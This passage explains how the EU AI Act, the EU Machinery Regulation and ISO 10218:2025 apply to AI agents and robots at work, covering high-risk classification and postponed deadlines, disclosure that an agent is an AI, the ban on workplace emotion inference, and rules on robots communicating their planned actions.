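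Whether the isolation planner counts as high-risk depends on where and how it is used. The category includes safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water, and some safety components of machinery. An agent in a power station might qualify, while one that only drafts paperwork in a furniture factory might not. The Act originally scheduled these duties for August 2026 and August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so an employer needs to check which date applies to its system.

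Under a separate duty, makers of agents that are not high-risk must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date. An employer can therefore call an agent Nora, but a technician who messages Nora must know that Nora is not a person. Disclosure alone would not guarantee careful checking, since ALEX-3's reviewers knew that it was an AI system.

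Since February 2025, the Act has also banned AI systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, such as facial expressions, except for medical or safety reasons. A system that estimates operators' trust from their faces could fall under the ban. An employer might argue that the system serves safety, but that would be difficult if it only predicted which movements people like.

The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, comes closest to regulating how a robot presents itself. Where relevant, machines with some autonomy and self-evolving behaviour must communicate their planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way. They must also respond to people appropriately, for example through words, gestures, facial expressions or body movement. A robot may therefore communicate through a face, but a decorative face that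 shows nothing about the robot's next action would not meet the requirement to communicate its plans.

ISO 10218:2025, the international standard for industrial robots, deals mainly with physical protection. One part covers the robot, and the other covers the complete installation, including the tools and the people around it. The 2025 edition incorporated earlier guidance on cobots, such as limits on contact force and the minimum distance between a robot and people. The assessment covers the whole task, so a cobot that is safe with a soft gripper may not be safe with a blade. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and it was written with robots on stable bases in mind. ISO has been developing a separate standard for robots that must balance, including walking humanoids.
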